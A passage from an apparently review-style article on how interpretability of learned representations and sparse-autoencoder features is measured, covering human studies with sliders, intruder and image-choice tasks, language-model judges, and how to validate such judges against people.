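*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) used a similar task but removed the percentage from the screen, because some participants in the earlier study had relied on it alone. People with plain sliders still tended to search by trying them one after another from the top of the screen, and at first they often moved away from the target as they found out what each slider did.

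### How many dimensions people can handle

Average completion rates for digits barely changed between five dimensions and ten, but the averages are misleading for the autoencoder. The median participant using it matched three of seven targets with five dimensions and only one with ten, the lowest result a person could have without being excluded. With the semi-supervised model, the median rose from five targets to six.

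In the think-aloud study, participants described about four of the semi-supervised model's ten continuous dimensions as doing little or nothing, so they could ignore those sliders and concentrate on the rest. Even so, their agreement that they understood many of the dimensions fell from 3.6 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. These results therefore don't show that people can cope with ten meaningful controls when a model is disentangled.

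Dang and colleagues varied the number of sliders more systematically. Their 138 online participants used between one and ten sliders to match faces made by StyleGAN2, an image generator. With each added slider, people made about 19% more adjustments, took about 23 seconds longer, and matched the faces less accurately. Each added slider also lowered the odds of a higher interpretability rating by about a third. The task became hard between five and ten sliders, and the researchers recommend showing at most three to five at once.

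That recommendation applies to sliders like those Dang and colleagues used. They found their dimensions with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, and always used the highest-ranked ones, so a task with ten sliders included subtler and possibly vaguer ones than a task with three. They acknowledge that clearer dimensions might allow a higher limit. The tasks also always went from fewest sliders to most, so practice should have made the later ones easier, while tiredness could have made them harder.

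The design of the controls also matters. When each slider had small preview pictures along it, people made about 17% fewer adjustments and chose more selectively which slider to move next, but they were not measurably faster or more accurate. A comparison of two representations should therefore use the same controls for both and not rely on the number of adjustments alone.

The task in its present form probably won't work for representations with hundreds of dimensions. Ross and colleagues suspect that 100 dimensions may be beyond human working memory unless only a few matter for any one example. They suggest letting users label and group the controls, or testing only some of the dimensions at a time. Researchers also struggle to find which dimensions encode which factor. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) automates this step because doing it by hand is slow and can give worse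 results.

### What later studies compared

Recent studies have tested how people use latent spaces, but mostly to compare interfaces. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 students to match pictures of wild animals using eight dimensions. One interface had sliders with previews. The other let people choose a region of the latent space, then adjust within it. People were about equally accurate with both, though the second took longer. Some complained that sliders had overlapping effects or changed several things at once, as one would expect if entanglement makes a representation harder to use. But the study didn't vary disentanglement, so it can't show how much the overlap hindered people.

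Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026), in *From Embeddings to Exploration*, compared an interactive map built from a β-VAE with a static map of the same data, so the conditions again differed in what people could do with the display. The interactive map helped 16 computer scientists reason about what would change a classifier's answer, while the static one sometimes showed the boundaries between classes more clearly.

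Two other studies come closer. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) had 21 people rate descriptions of images, including some from a disentangled model and some from a sparse model without disentanglement. These ratings don't show whether anyone could use the representation. Kuwahara, Kawanami and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Perceptual Reliability of Latent Attribute Control in Diffusion-Based Fashion Generation*, compared computed measures of control over clothing images with the judgements of 37 people. Their measures concern directions in the latent space and similarity of meaning, and do not include DCI or MIG.

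*Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.95 between DCI scores and interpretability, but the study had no human participants. It measures interpretability by using LIME, or a similar method called SHAP, to compute which dimensions matter for each factor, and then measuring how much these importances differ between factors. It applies these methods to the same classifiers that supply the DCI scores.

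The reported correlation is unsurprising because it is mostly between two ways of computing nearly the same thing. It is therefore little evidence about people. In the earlier example, encoder B stores shape and size in the same dimension, so the importances for the two factors are identical and the interpretability measure is 0. Encoder A stores them in different dimensions, so the importances don't overlap and the measure is 1. Their DCI disentanglement scores are also 0 for B and 1 for A.

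Researchers still treat such scores as measures of interpretability. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026), for example, uses three computed measures of how well parts of a representation match and control particular skills, and calls them interpretability metrics.

Ross and colleagues didn't include the β-VAE score, and it has even less human evidence behind it. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) found nearly perfect scores for several models trained on simple shapes, but when the researchers looked at the pictures, generally only two of the five factors seemed well learnt. The researchers judged the pictures themselves, without independent participants, so their finding is a reason to doubt the score but not a measurement.

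Dang and colleagues proposed a study that would vary both the number of sliders and the degree of disentanglement. It could show whether a high disentanglement score still helps people when there are many dimensions. If it included models on which DCI and MIG disagree, it could also show which score better predicts how well people can use a representation. Nobody appears to have run the study.

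## Testing whether people understand single features of large networks

Interactive reconstruction needs a decoder and a manageable number of sliders, but a large vision or language model usually has no decoder that could redraw its input, and its representation can have thousands of features. MIG and DCI can't be used either because, as Klindt and colleagues point out, nobody knows the true factors behind such a network's data. Researchers therefore test one feature at a time, showing people inputs that make it *fire* (take a high value) and checking whether they can work out what it responds to. They then use the results from a sample of features to estimate how interpretable the whole network is.

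### The word that doesn't belong

An early test of this kind is *word intrusion*, which Klindt and colleagues credit to Chang and colleagues (2009). Chang's group designed it for topic models, programs that find themes in a set of documents and rank words by how strongly they belong to each theme. A participant sees the top five words of one topic, shuffled with an intruder that ranks low in that topic but high in another, and tries to pick out the intruder. In "goal, referee, enzyme, striker, offside, penalty", it is obviously "enzyme". If the top five words have nothing in common, the participant has to guess and has a one in six chance of being right.

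The test works for any representation whose dimensions rank words. Klindt and colleagues describe two later uses on word embeddings, lists of numbers that encode what words mean. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) converted ordinary embeddings into sparse ones, and people's accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. Murphy and colleagues (2012) found a much larger difference with another sparse method, for which people's accuracy was 92%, compared with 46% for a standard method. Murphy's two representations were about equally good at predicting people's behaviour and brain activity, so a representation can become far easier to read without becoming better at other tasks.

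Word intrusion tests only the top-ranked words of each dimension. A dimension with five football terms at the top might also give fairly high values to words about weddings, and participants would not find out.

### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to image networks in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They tested units of Inception V1, an image classifier. Each unit was a *feature map*, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the picture.

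Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly, so guessing would score 50%. The strong references were either ordinary photographs or *feature visualisations*, synthetic images that a program makes by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible.

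The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline, but they worked better than the synthetic images. In the first experiment, ten people averaged 92% accuracy with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and were close to chance without reference images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between lay participants and people who knew this kind of network, which suggests that similar studies could recruit lay participants online.

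Participants' 92% accuracy on Inception V1 doesn't show that they understood its units precisely, because the questions were easy by design. The researchers wanted an upper limit on how much the references could help, so they took the two photographs from opposite extremes of each unit's activation range. Suppose a unit fires at dogs' eyes. A participant who thinks it fires at dogs will still choose the right photograph nearly every time, because the other one probably has no dog in it.

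### Covering part of the picture

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, much of the same team, used a form of counterfactual simulation to test whether people could tell which part of an image activates a unit, such as a dog's eye rather than the whole dog.

1. Take a photograph that strongly activates the unit.
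2. Make two copies and cover part of each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide. In one copy, the square goes where it reduces the activation most, and in the other where it reduces it least.
3. Show the participant nine reference images for the unit and the two copies.
4. Ask which copy activates the unit more.

Someone who knows that the unit responds to eyes should choose the copy with the eyes still visible, while someone who knows only that it responds to dogs may have to guess.

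The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each of them either one kind of reference or none. Without references, accuracy was already 60%. It was about 67% with synthetic images and between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

Even this small gain looks less impressive given that two rules requiring no knowledge of the unit each scored 63%. One is to always choose the copy that leaves the main object visible, and the other is to always choose the copy whose square covers the plainer region. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. People did worse on questions where the two squares changed the activation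 by similar amounts, so part of the drop from 92% to about 66% with photographs comes from harder questions. The rest is probably because people knew roughly which pictures strongly activate a unit but not what in the picture it responds to.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes another version of this design, with 191 participants, that compared an older kind of synthetic image with a newer kind called MACO.

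### A control with uninformative images

The two-image task also has a flaw that went unnoticed for years. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) exposed it by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to, so people should have scored 50%.

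Participants scored 60.0% (95% interval 58.1 to 62.0) on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% (95% interval 51.3 to 55.9) on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. The control involved 62 people for ResNet-50 and 46 for ViT-B/32.

Participants could use the weakly activating references to choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If those references show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other photograph is probably the one that strongly activates the unit. Borowski and colleagues' condition without references couldn't reveal this shortcut because it removed the weakly activating images too.

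The shortcut affects comparisons between models because it helps people more with some models than with others. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reported in 2023 that people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly more interpretable. But the ResNet-50 score is 23 points above its new baseline, and the ViT-B/32 score is about 26 points above its own, so the order reverses.

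The reversal is fragile because it depends on subtracting the baseline. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement, as Mayne and colleagues did for language models' explanations, gives 57.5% (23/40) for ResNet-50 and 56.9% (26.4/46.4) for ViT-B/32, which is nearly a tie. The control is stronger evidence against ranking models by a three-point difference in raw accuracy than it is for calling ViT-B/32 more interpretable.

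### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks in which participants can't reach the answer by eliminating a wrong one. In both, participants first see a MACO image for the feature, nine photographs that make it fire strongly, and a heat map of each photograph showing where the feature fires. The heat maps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture and records how the feature's value changes.

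- **Localizability.** The participant sees a new picture and clicks where the feature should fire.
- **Semanticity.** The participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence from 1 to 5.

To score a click, the researchers make a heat map of the new picture and find $p$, the proportion of its pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one. They also find $p_\mu$, the same proportion for a pixel of average heat. The score is

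$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[6pt] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature fires only at a dog's eyes. Most of the picture is then cold, and a pixel of average heat is hotter than 80% of it ($p_\mu = 0.8$). A click near the eyes, on a pixel hotter than 95% of the picture, scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15/0.2 = 0.875$. A click on the dog's back, at $p = 0.6$, scores 0.375.

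Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but it is the score for clicking a pixel of average heat, not the average score for random clicking. If people click every pixel with equal probability, their average score is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.5 when the average heat equals the median heat and 0.35 in the example. The scale is therefore somewhat harder on features that fire in a small area.

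The researchers compute two scores for the descriptions. *Plausibility* is how well a description matches small crops from the nine photographs, taken around the point where the feature fires most. They measure this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A description paired with the wrong feature's crops scores about 0.19. *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, also measured with a model. It is low when people describe the feature differently, even if each description is plausible.

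### Six models compared

The team tested six vision transformers. Two of them, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were supervised, meaning they learned from labelled images. The other four were *foundation models*, which learn from large collections without such labels and serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. All four were about the size of ViT-B.

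The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model's final representation, which gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. Picking features at random could have produced a very different mix for each model, so the researchers used the same 559 photographs for all six and selected the three features that contributed most to a classifier's decision on each photograph. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model. A pilot had suggested that a limited budget is better spent on more features than on more answers about each one.

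About 440 people took part online. The analysis covers roughly 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the practice questions and attention checks. The table gives the median score for each model, with localizability multiplied by 100, and the average confidence.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
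| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues speculate that foundation models may do well partly by developing "superhuman" features, which work for the task but make little sense to people. The study did not test this.

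The size of the lead in localizability depends on the method used to make the heat maps. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heat maps from another method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The plausibility results were more stable, with the two supervised models taking the top two places each time the researchers rescored the descriptions with one of six other image-and-text models.

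A habit of clicking on the main object could also favour the supervised models. They learned to name what a picture shows, so their most important features may tend to be on that object. Zimmermann and colleagues found that a rule based on the main object alone did better than guessing. Colin and colleagues report no group that clicked without seeing the explanations, so it is unclear how much this habit would raise each model's score. The supervised models' lead is more convincing when people write descriptions, because that task doesn't require finding anything in a new picture.

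People's confidence was a poor guide to interpretability, since they felt surest about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Researchers who inspect a few DINOv2 features and find them clear could easily be overconfident too.

Across the six models, localizability and plausibility were strongly correlated (r = 0.84), and Colin and colleagues think that one of the two tasks may be enough in future. That might be true for ranking models, but using only one task seems riskier for individual features, because their examples include features that people could point to but not name, or name but not point to. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked 16 people to describe two SAE features and then predict how strongly each would fire in different parts of new pictures. Most people correctly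 identified "branches" and "water", but their predictions were much less reliable. Correlations with the true values averaged 0.51 and 0.63 for the two features and varied widely between people.

### What went with interpretability

Colin and colleagues compared the models' interpretability with their performance on three tasks: classifying images, labelling every pixel by category, and telling which patches belong to the same object. They found no statistically significant correlations and concluded that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

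Six models are too few to show that more capable models are harder to interpret. The correlation between localizability and classification accuracy was −0.48, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.93 to +0.54. The correlation between plausibility and pixel labelling was −0.77. All six correlations for classification and pixel labelling were negative, so the pattern may well be real. The study does show that better performance doesn't automatically bring more interpretable features.

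Two other properties correlated strongly with interpretability. One was *locality*, the degree to which a feature fires in a small part of the picture. Colin and colleagues measure it from the heat map $x$, which has $n$ pixels:

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

Here $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the heat values and $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the heat map (1, 0, 0, 0) has $H = 1$, (1, 1, 0, 0) has 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) has 0. $H$ does not depend on whether the hot pixels are next to each other.

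Locality correlated with localizability at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. The first two figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used RISE heat maps to measure locality, to score the clicks and to choose the crops for plausibility. Agreement compares only what people wrote, so its correlation is the least likely to be inflated this way, but it is also the weakest evidence of the three, with a p-value of 0.048. However, features that fire in a small area are harder to score well on with clicks, and the models with such features still did better. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

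The other property was coarse semantic alignment, which is agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset of human judgements, this correlated with the three interpretability scores at 0.84 to 0.85. On a second, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71, which is not significant with six models. The scores showed no clear relationship with agreement about fine distinctions, such as which of two butterflies looks more like a third, or with whether a model focuses on the same parts of a picture as people do.

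Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and coarse alignment may simply occur together in these six models. Training several versions of one model, varying only how strongly the training rewards locality, would test this much better than adding more models to the correlation.

### Neurons or learned features

Borowski and colleagues tested a network's own units. Colin and colleagues instead tested SAE features, because neurons have long been thought to mix unrelated concepts. The standard example, which Anthropic (2023) repeated when it introduced its own SAE features, is a neuron in Inception V1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If neurons do mix concepts, a low score might only mean that the researchers tested the wrong unit. In earlier tests with people, some of Colin's team compared neurons with learned features in convolutional networks and found that relying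 on neurons can hide differences between models.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the original examples, argued that the field had misread this evidence. The essay attributes the confusing late layers of Inception V1 to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

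Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. Many apparent mixtures of concepts developed from a single concept. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then went on to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

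The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Such audits provide a different kind of evidence from a test in which strangers make predictions that can be wrong. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. The two numbers are compatible, because people can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

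Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in a newer Qwen model have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, though some mix concepts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that measurement on 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Even if a person could understand every neuron, explaining one prediction of a large model would mean examining a great many of them.

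Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire, a distinction that affects every test in this section. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both in a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A participant who saw only the two texts might reasonably call the neuron incoherent, because one concerns computer security and the other the New Testament. The same participant would understand the neuron at once if shown the word it promotes.

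Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, so more than 1% of neurons could have several meanings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

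Colin and colleagues may still have chosen a sensible unit. The new work on language models is mainly about neurons inside the feed-forward layers, whereas their SAEs take apart each model's final representation. That representation belongs to the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its results. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to pack extra concepts into the residual stream but not into those neurons, partly because doing so everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, it makes sense to use SAE features for the final representation and neurons inside the layers.

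When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start, only 50 to 84% of the original features had a close match in the new set, although leaving out the unmatched features changed no model's localizability by more than 3.3 points. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt designed the direction to do this, so SAE features may not behave the same way. But if one did, participants who saw only the images that activate it most strongly would miss what it represents at lower strengths, just as they would miss the *Titanic* neuron's response to steam engines.

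A fair comparison would show people neurons and SAE features from the same layer of the same model without telling them which is which. The examples should include moderate activations as well as the strongest ones. For a language model, some participants should also see which words each unit promotes, or the test would count the "John" neuron as a failure.

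## Replacing participants with a language model

A test with people can cover only a small sample of a large network's features. Participants in the study by Chiaburu and colleagues took about 25 minutes to work through two features. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 features each. At the same pace, one person would need more than 13,000 hours to work through a single SAE.

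Many researchers therefore use a model in place of participants. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 representations of an image network using three models that can read both images and text. Each model made 19,800 judgements about which of two features had the more coherent set of images. The models saw every pair twice, with the positions swapped the second time, in case they favoured one side.

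### Simulated users before language models

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) simulates participants without a language model. Its method, SimEvals, trains an ordinary machine-learning model on what a participant would see, such as a record and an explanation, and tests it on new cases. If the model still answers incorrectly after training on many examples, the explanation probably lacks the information people need.

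In one task, users had to predict whether raising one value in a record would raise a classifier's output. With LIME explanations, the simulated user was right 99.7% of the time and people were right 69.4% of the time. With two other kinds of explanation or none, the simulated user was right 60 to 65% of the time and people 41 to 49%. SimEvals correctly identified LIME as the most helpful explanation but overestimated people's accuracy with it by about 30 percentage points.

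LIME, Anchor and no explanation also ranked in the same order with SimEvals as with Hase and Bansal's participants. This is weaker evidence because the simulated user saw explanations of the test cases. Hase and Bansal withheld those explanations in their forward test to avoid giving away the answers. Chen and colleagues recommend SimEvals for choosing which explanations to test with people, not for replacing those tests.

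### Describe, then predict

For SAE features, the usual procedure needs two language models, or one model in two roles. The version that Jin and colleagues used goes like this:

1. Collect texts that activate the feature and mark the words where it fires.
2. Show 15 of them to an *explainer*, which describes the feature in at most 30 words.
3. Give the description and 15 new texts to a *judge*, which lists the texts where it expects the feature to fire.
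4. Score the feature by the proportion of correct predictions.

In their example, the marked words include "round", "circular" and "cylindrical", and the description refers to round or circular shapes. The judge should pick a text about a watch with a circular bezel and reject one about a Syrian widow.

This version is a form of *detection*, in which the judge decides whether a feature fires anywhere in a text. In *simulation*, an older and more expensive method, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires at each word. In *fuzzing*, the judge sees a text with some words marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature for American football positions, for which the judge should accept a mark on "tight end" and reject one on "about".

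The proportion of correct predictions depends on the mix of texts. If the feature fires in 5 of the 15, a judge that always answers "none" scores 67%. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) avoids this by using four active and four inactive texts and taking the harmonic mean of two proportions, the active texts the judge accepts ($r^+$) and the inactive texts it rejects ($r^-$):

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}.$$

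A judge that always answers "none" now gets 0, and so does one that always answers "yes".

Some researchers skip the prediction. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly, describes the feature and grades it by a rubric. This is simpler, but the description isn't tested on new texts, so one that is plausible but wrong can go unnoticed.

### Is it the feature or the description?

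A low score can mean that the feature is incoherent or that the explainer described it badly. One of the new texts in the example mentions the "eleventh round" of a racing series. If the feature fires there too, a judge that follows the description will misjudge that text. A person might find the feature clear and add to the description that it also responds to "round" in other senses.

Some features may also be hard to put into a sentence, like those that Colin and colleagues' participants could point to but not name. The explainer's prompt, the choice of examples and the judge can all change the score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), such choices dominated the variance in scores. Two SAEs' scores are therefore comparable only if the same pipeline produced both.

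High scores can also mislead. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. A rule that didn't use the descriptions reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect marks) of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read them. A high score on such data is little evidence that a description is good, although the result doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong.

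### Finding the intruder without a description

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, got rid of the description by extending word intrusion to whole passages.

1. Rank a feature's activations by strength, divide them into tenths and pick one tenth at random.
2. Draw four short passages from that tenth and mark the words where the feature fires.
3. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other features but not this one, and mark random words in it.
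4. Ask a person or a model which of the five is the intruder. Guessing is right 20% of the time.
5. Repeat with other passages and strengths. The feature's score is the proportion of correct answers.

In a test on 56 features from SmolLM2, a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

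Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task on the same features, and the rank correlation between its scores and people's was 0.85. With 56 features, the 95% interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.91. People usually scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose see this as a good sign because it suggests Claude wasn't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

They also tried a score that takes much less compute. A small model computes an embedding of each passage, and the score is high if passages that activate the feature lie closer to each other than to other passages. Its correlation with people's scores was only 0.48. An embedding represents the whole passage and is not very sensitive to the marked words, so a feature that activates on one common word in unrelated passages will score low even though it is coherent.

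On the same 56 features, fuzzing correlated with people's scores at 0.69 and detection at 0.50. This is consistent with the concern that descriptions add noise. But the people were looking for intruders, so a model doing the same task had an advantage over fuzzing and detection.

The main weakness is that the human judges were Paulo and Belrose. They had designed the task and knew what SAE features tend to look like, so outsiders might well do worse. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.87, while Claude's correlated with one judge's at 0.86 and with the other's at 0.69. These figures are rough because each judge answered only three to five questions per feature in this set, but the choice of judge could change how good the model looks.

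### Three validation studies from 2026

Jin and colleagues, Chiaburu and colleagues, and Liu, Li and colleagues (*From Input to Output*, 2026) also checked their automated scores against people. The correlations look similar, but they measure different things.

| Study | People | Features | What people did | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | the 2 authors | 56 | found the intruder | 0.85 |
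| Jin and colleagues | 3 annotators | 30 | described features, then predicted | 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 researchers | 40 | rated descriptions from 1 to 5 | 0.81 and 0.78 |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | 16 (of 21) | 2 | described features, then predicted | 0.62, across 14 images |

Jin and colleagues' annotators carried out the whole procedure, writing their own descriptions and then making 450 predictions each. Of these predictions, 97.3% matched GPT-5-mini's. The correlation of 0.74 is an average over the three annotators, whose individual figures were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. Without a figure for how well the annotators agreed with each other, we can't tell whether the 0.63 reflects a poor judge model or an erratic annotator.

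Liu and colleagues measured how well a language model's ratings agree with people's. Two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders rated how plausibly a description linked the texts that activate a feature to the words it promotes. Neither saw the other's ratings or those of the model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers' ratings correlated at 0.87 with each other, and the model agreed with each researcher nearly as well. But the researchers were experts rating finished descriptions, which is a different task from having non-experts work out what a feature does.

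The sample of 40 deliberately included low, middle and high scores. This is a good test of whether a judge can tell good descriptions from bad ones, but it probably raises the correlation above what an ordinary sample would give. When GPT-5.6-Sol rescored 250 features, most of which had passed the original test, its ratings correlated with DeepSeek's at only 0.65.

Chiaburu and colleagues computed their correlation across images, not features. They used only two features, both easy to name, so the study can't show whether the model would rank a clear feature above a muddled one. The 95% interval is also very wide, from 0.13 to 0.87, and the researchers had excluded five participants whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. The model was given another model's captions of small patches instead of the pictures themselves, so a low score could be due to poor captions.

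### How 97% agreement can go with a correlation of 0.74

Jin and colleagues' two figures are compatible because agreement counts matching answers, while correlation measures whether the person and the model rate the same features above or below average. If nearly all features score about the same, a few different answers are enough to change their order.

A match rate of 97.3% means about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. With 15 texts per feature, each disagreement separates the person's score from the model's by 1/15, or 6.7 points. If both sets of scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and $D$ is the difference between the two scores for a feature, then

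$$r = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the 12 disagreements fall on 12 of the 30 features, half in each direction. Then $\mathrm{Var}(D) = \frac{12}{30}\times\left(\frac{1}{15}\right)^2 \approx 0.0018$. These disagreements give a correlation of about 0.75 if the standard deviation is 6 points, and about 0.99 if it is 25 points.

The study's scores were probably bunched like this, since the two kinds of SAE in the sample both averaged about 0.92. High agreement is reassuring for checking only whether most features are predictable. It is less helpful for ranking features or choosing between SAEs, and four of the five kinds that Jin and colleagues compared were within 1.2 points of each other.

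Raw agreement can also be high because one answer is much more common than the other. If two people each say "no" to 90% of texts at random, they will agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Liu and colleagues' two researchers agreed on 92.5% of pass-or-fail decisions. About 57% would have been expected by chance, so kappa was 0.83.

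### Validating a judge before relying on it

1. **Give people and the model the same task.** They should see the same examples, marks and instructions. The people should resemble those who will eventually use the features, and they shouldn't see the model's answers. The result covers only that task, so a judge that predicts activations well may still be a poor guide to steering.
2. **Sample across the score range.** Score a large set of features with the model, split them into five bands and draw equally from each. For a true correlation around 0.8, 40 features give a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.89, and 100 features give 0.72 to 0.86. To estimate agreement on ordinary features, weight each band by its real share.
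3. **Collect enough answers per feature.** With 15 intruder questions and 65% accuracy, a feature's score has a standard error of 12 points. Such noise lowers the correlation even if the judge is excellent.
4. **Have at least two people judge every feature.** Their agreement is the practical ceiling. A very consistent model can go slightly above it, because its own answers add less noise. If two people correlate at 0.87, the limit for a model's correlation with either one is about $\sqrt{0.87} \approx 0.93$. But if people correlate at only 0.4, the task needs fixing before anyone automates it.
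5. **Report more than one number.** Give the correlation, kappa and the average difference between the model's scores and people's. If the comparison is between two kinds of SAE, check the difference separately for each. A judge that is equally harsh on both does no harm, but one that is harsher on one kind can reverse the result.
6. **Try to fool the judge.** Give it descriptions of the wrong features, or none at all. The score should fall to chance. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, their score fell from 0.35 to about zero, as it should.
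7. **Repeat the check when the judge or the features change.** On Paulo and Belrose's 56 features, Claude's scores correlated with people's at 0.84 by the ordinary (Pearson) measure, but those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, correlated at only 0.64. A new judge can answer the old questions, so researchers should keep the human answers. New kinds of features, or a move from text to images, call for new answers from people.

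## Checking whether a measure tracks usefulness

A judge that passes these checks scores features much as people would on the same task, but the features it scores highly may not be more useful. Agreement between scores such as MIG and DCI doesn't show usefulness either. To test whether a score tracks usefulness, a researcher has to measure how well people or programs perform with many different models, then check whether they perform better with the models that have better scores.

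### Comparing ranks over many models

1. **Choose the use.** A score can go with prediction and not with control or with performance on a real job.
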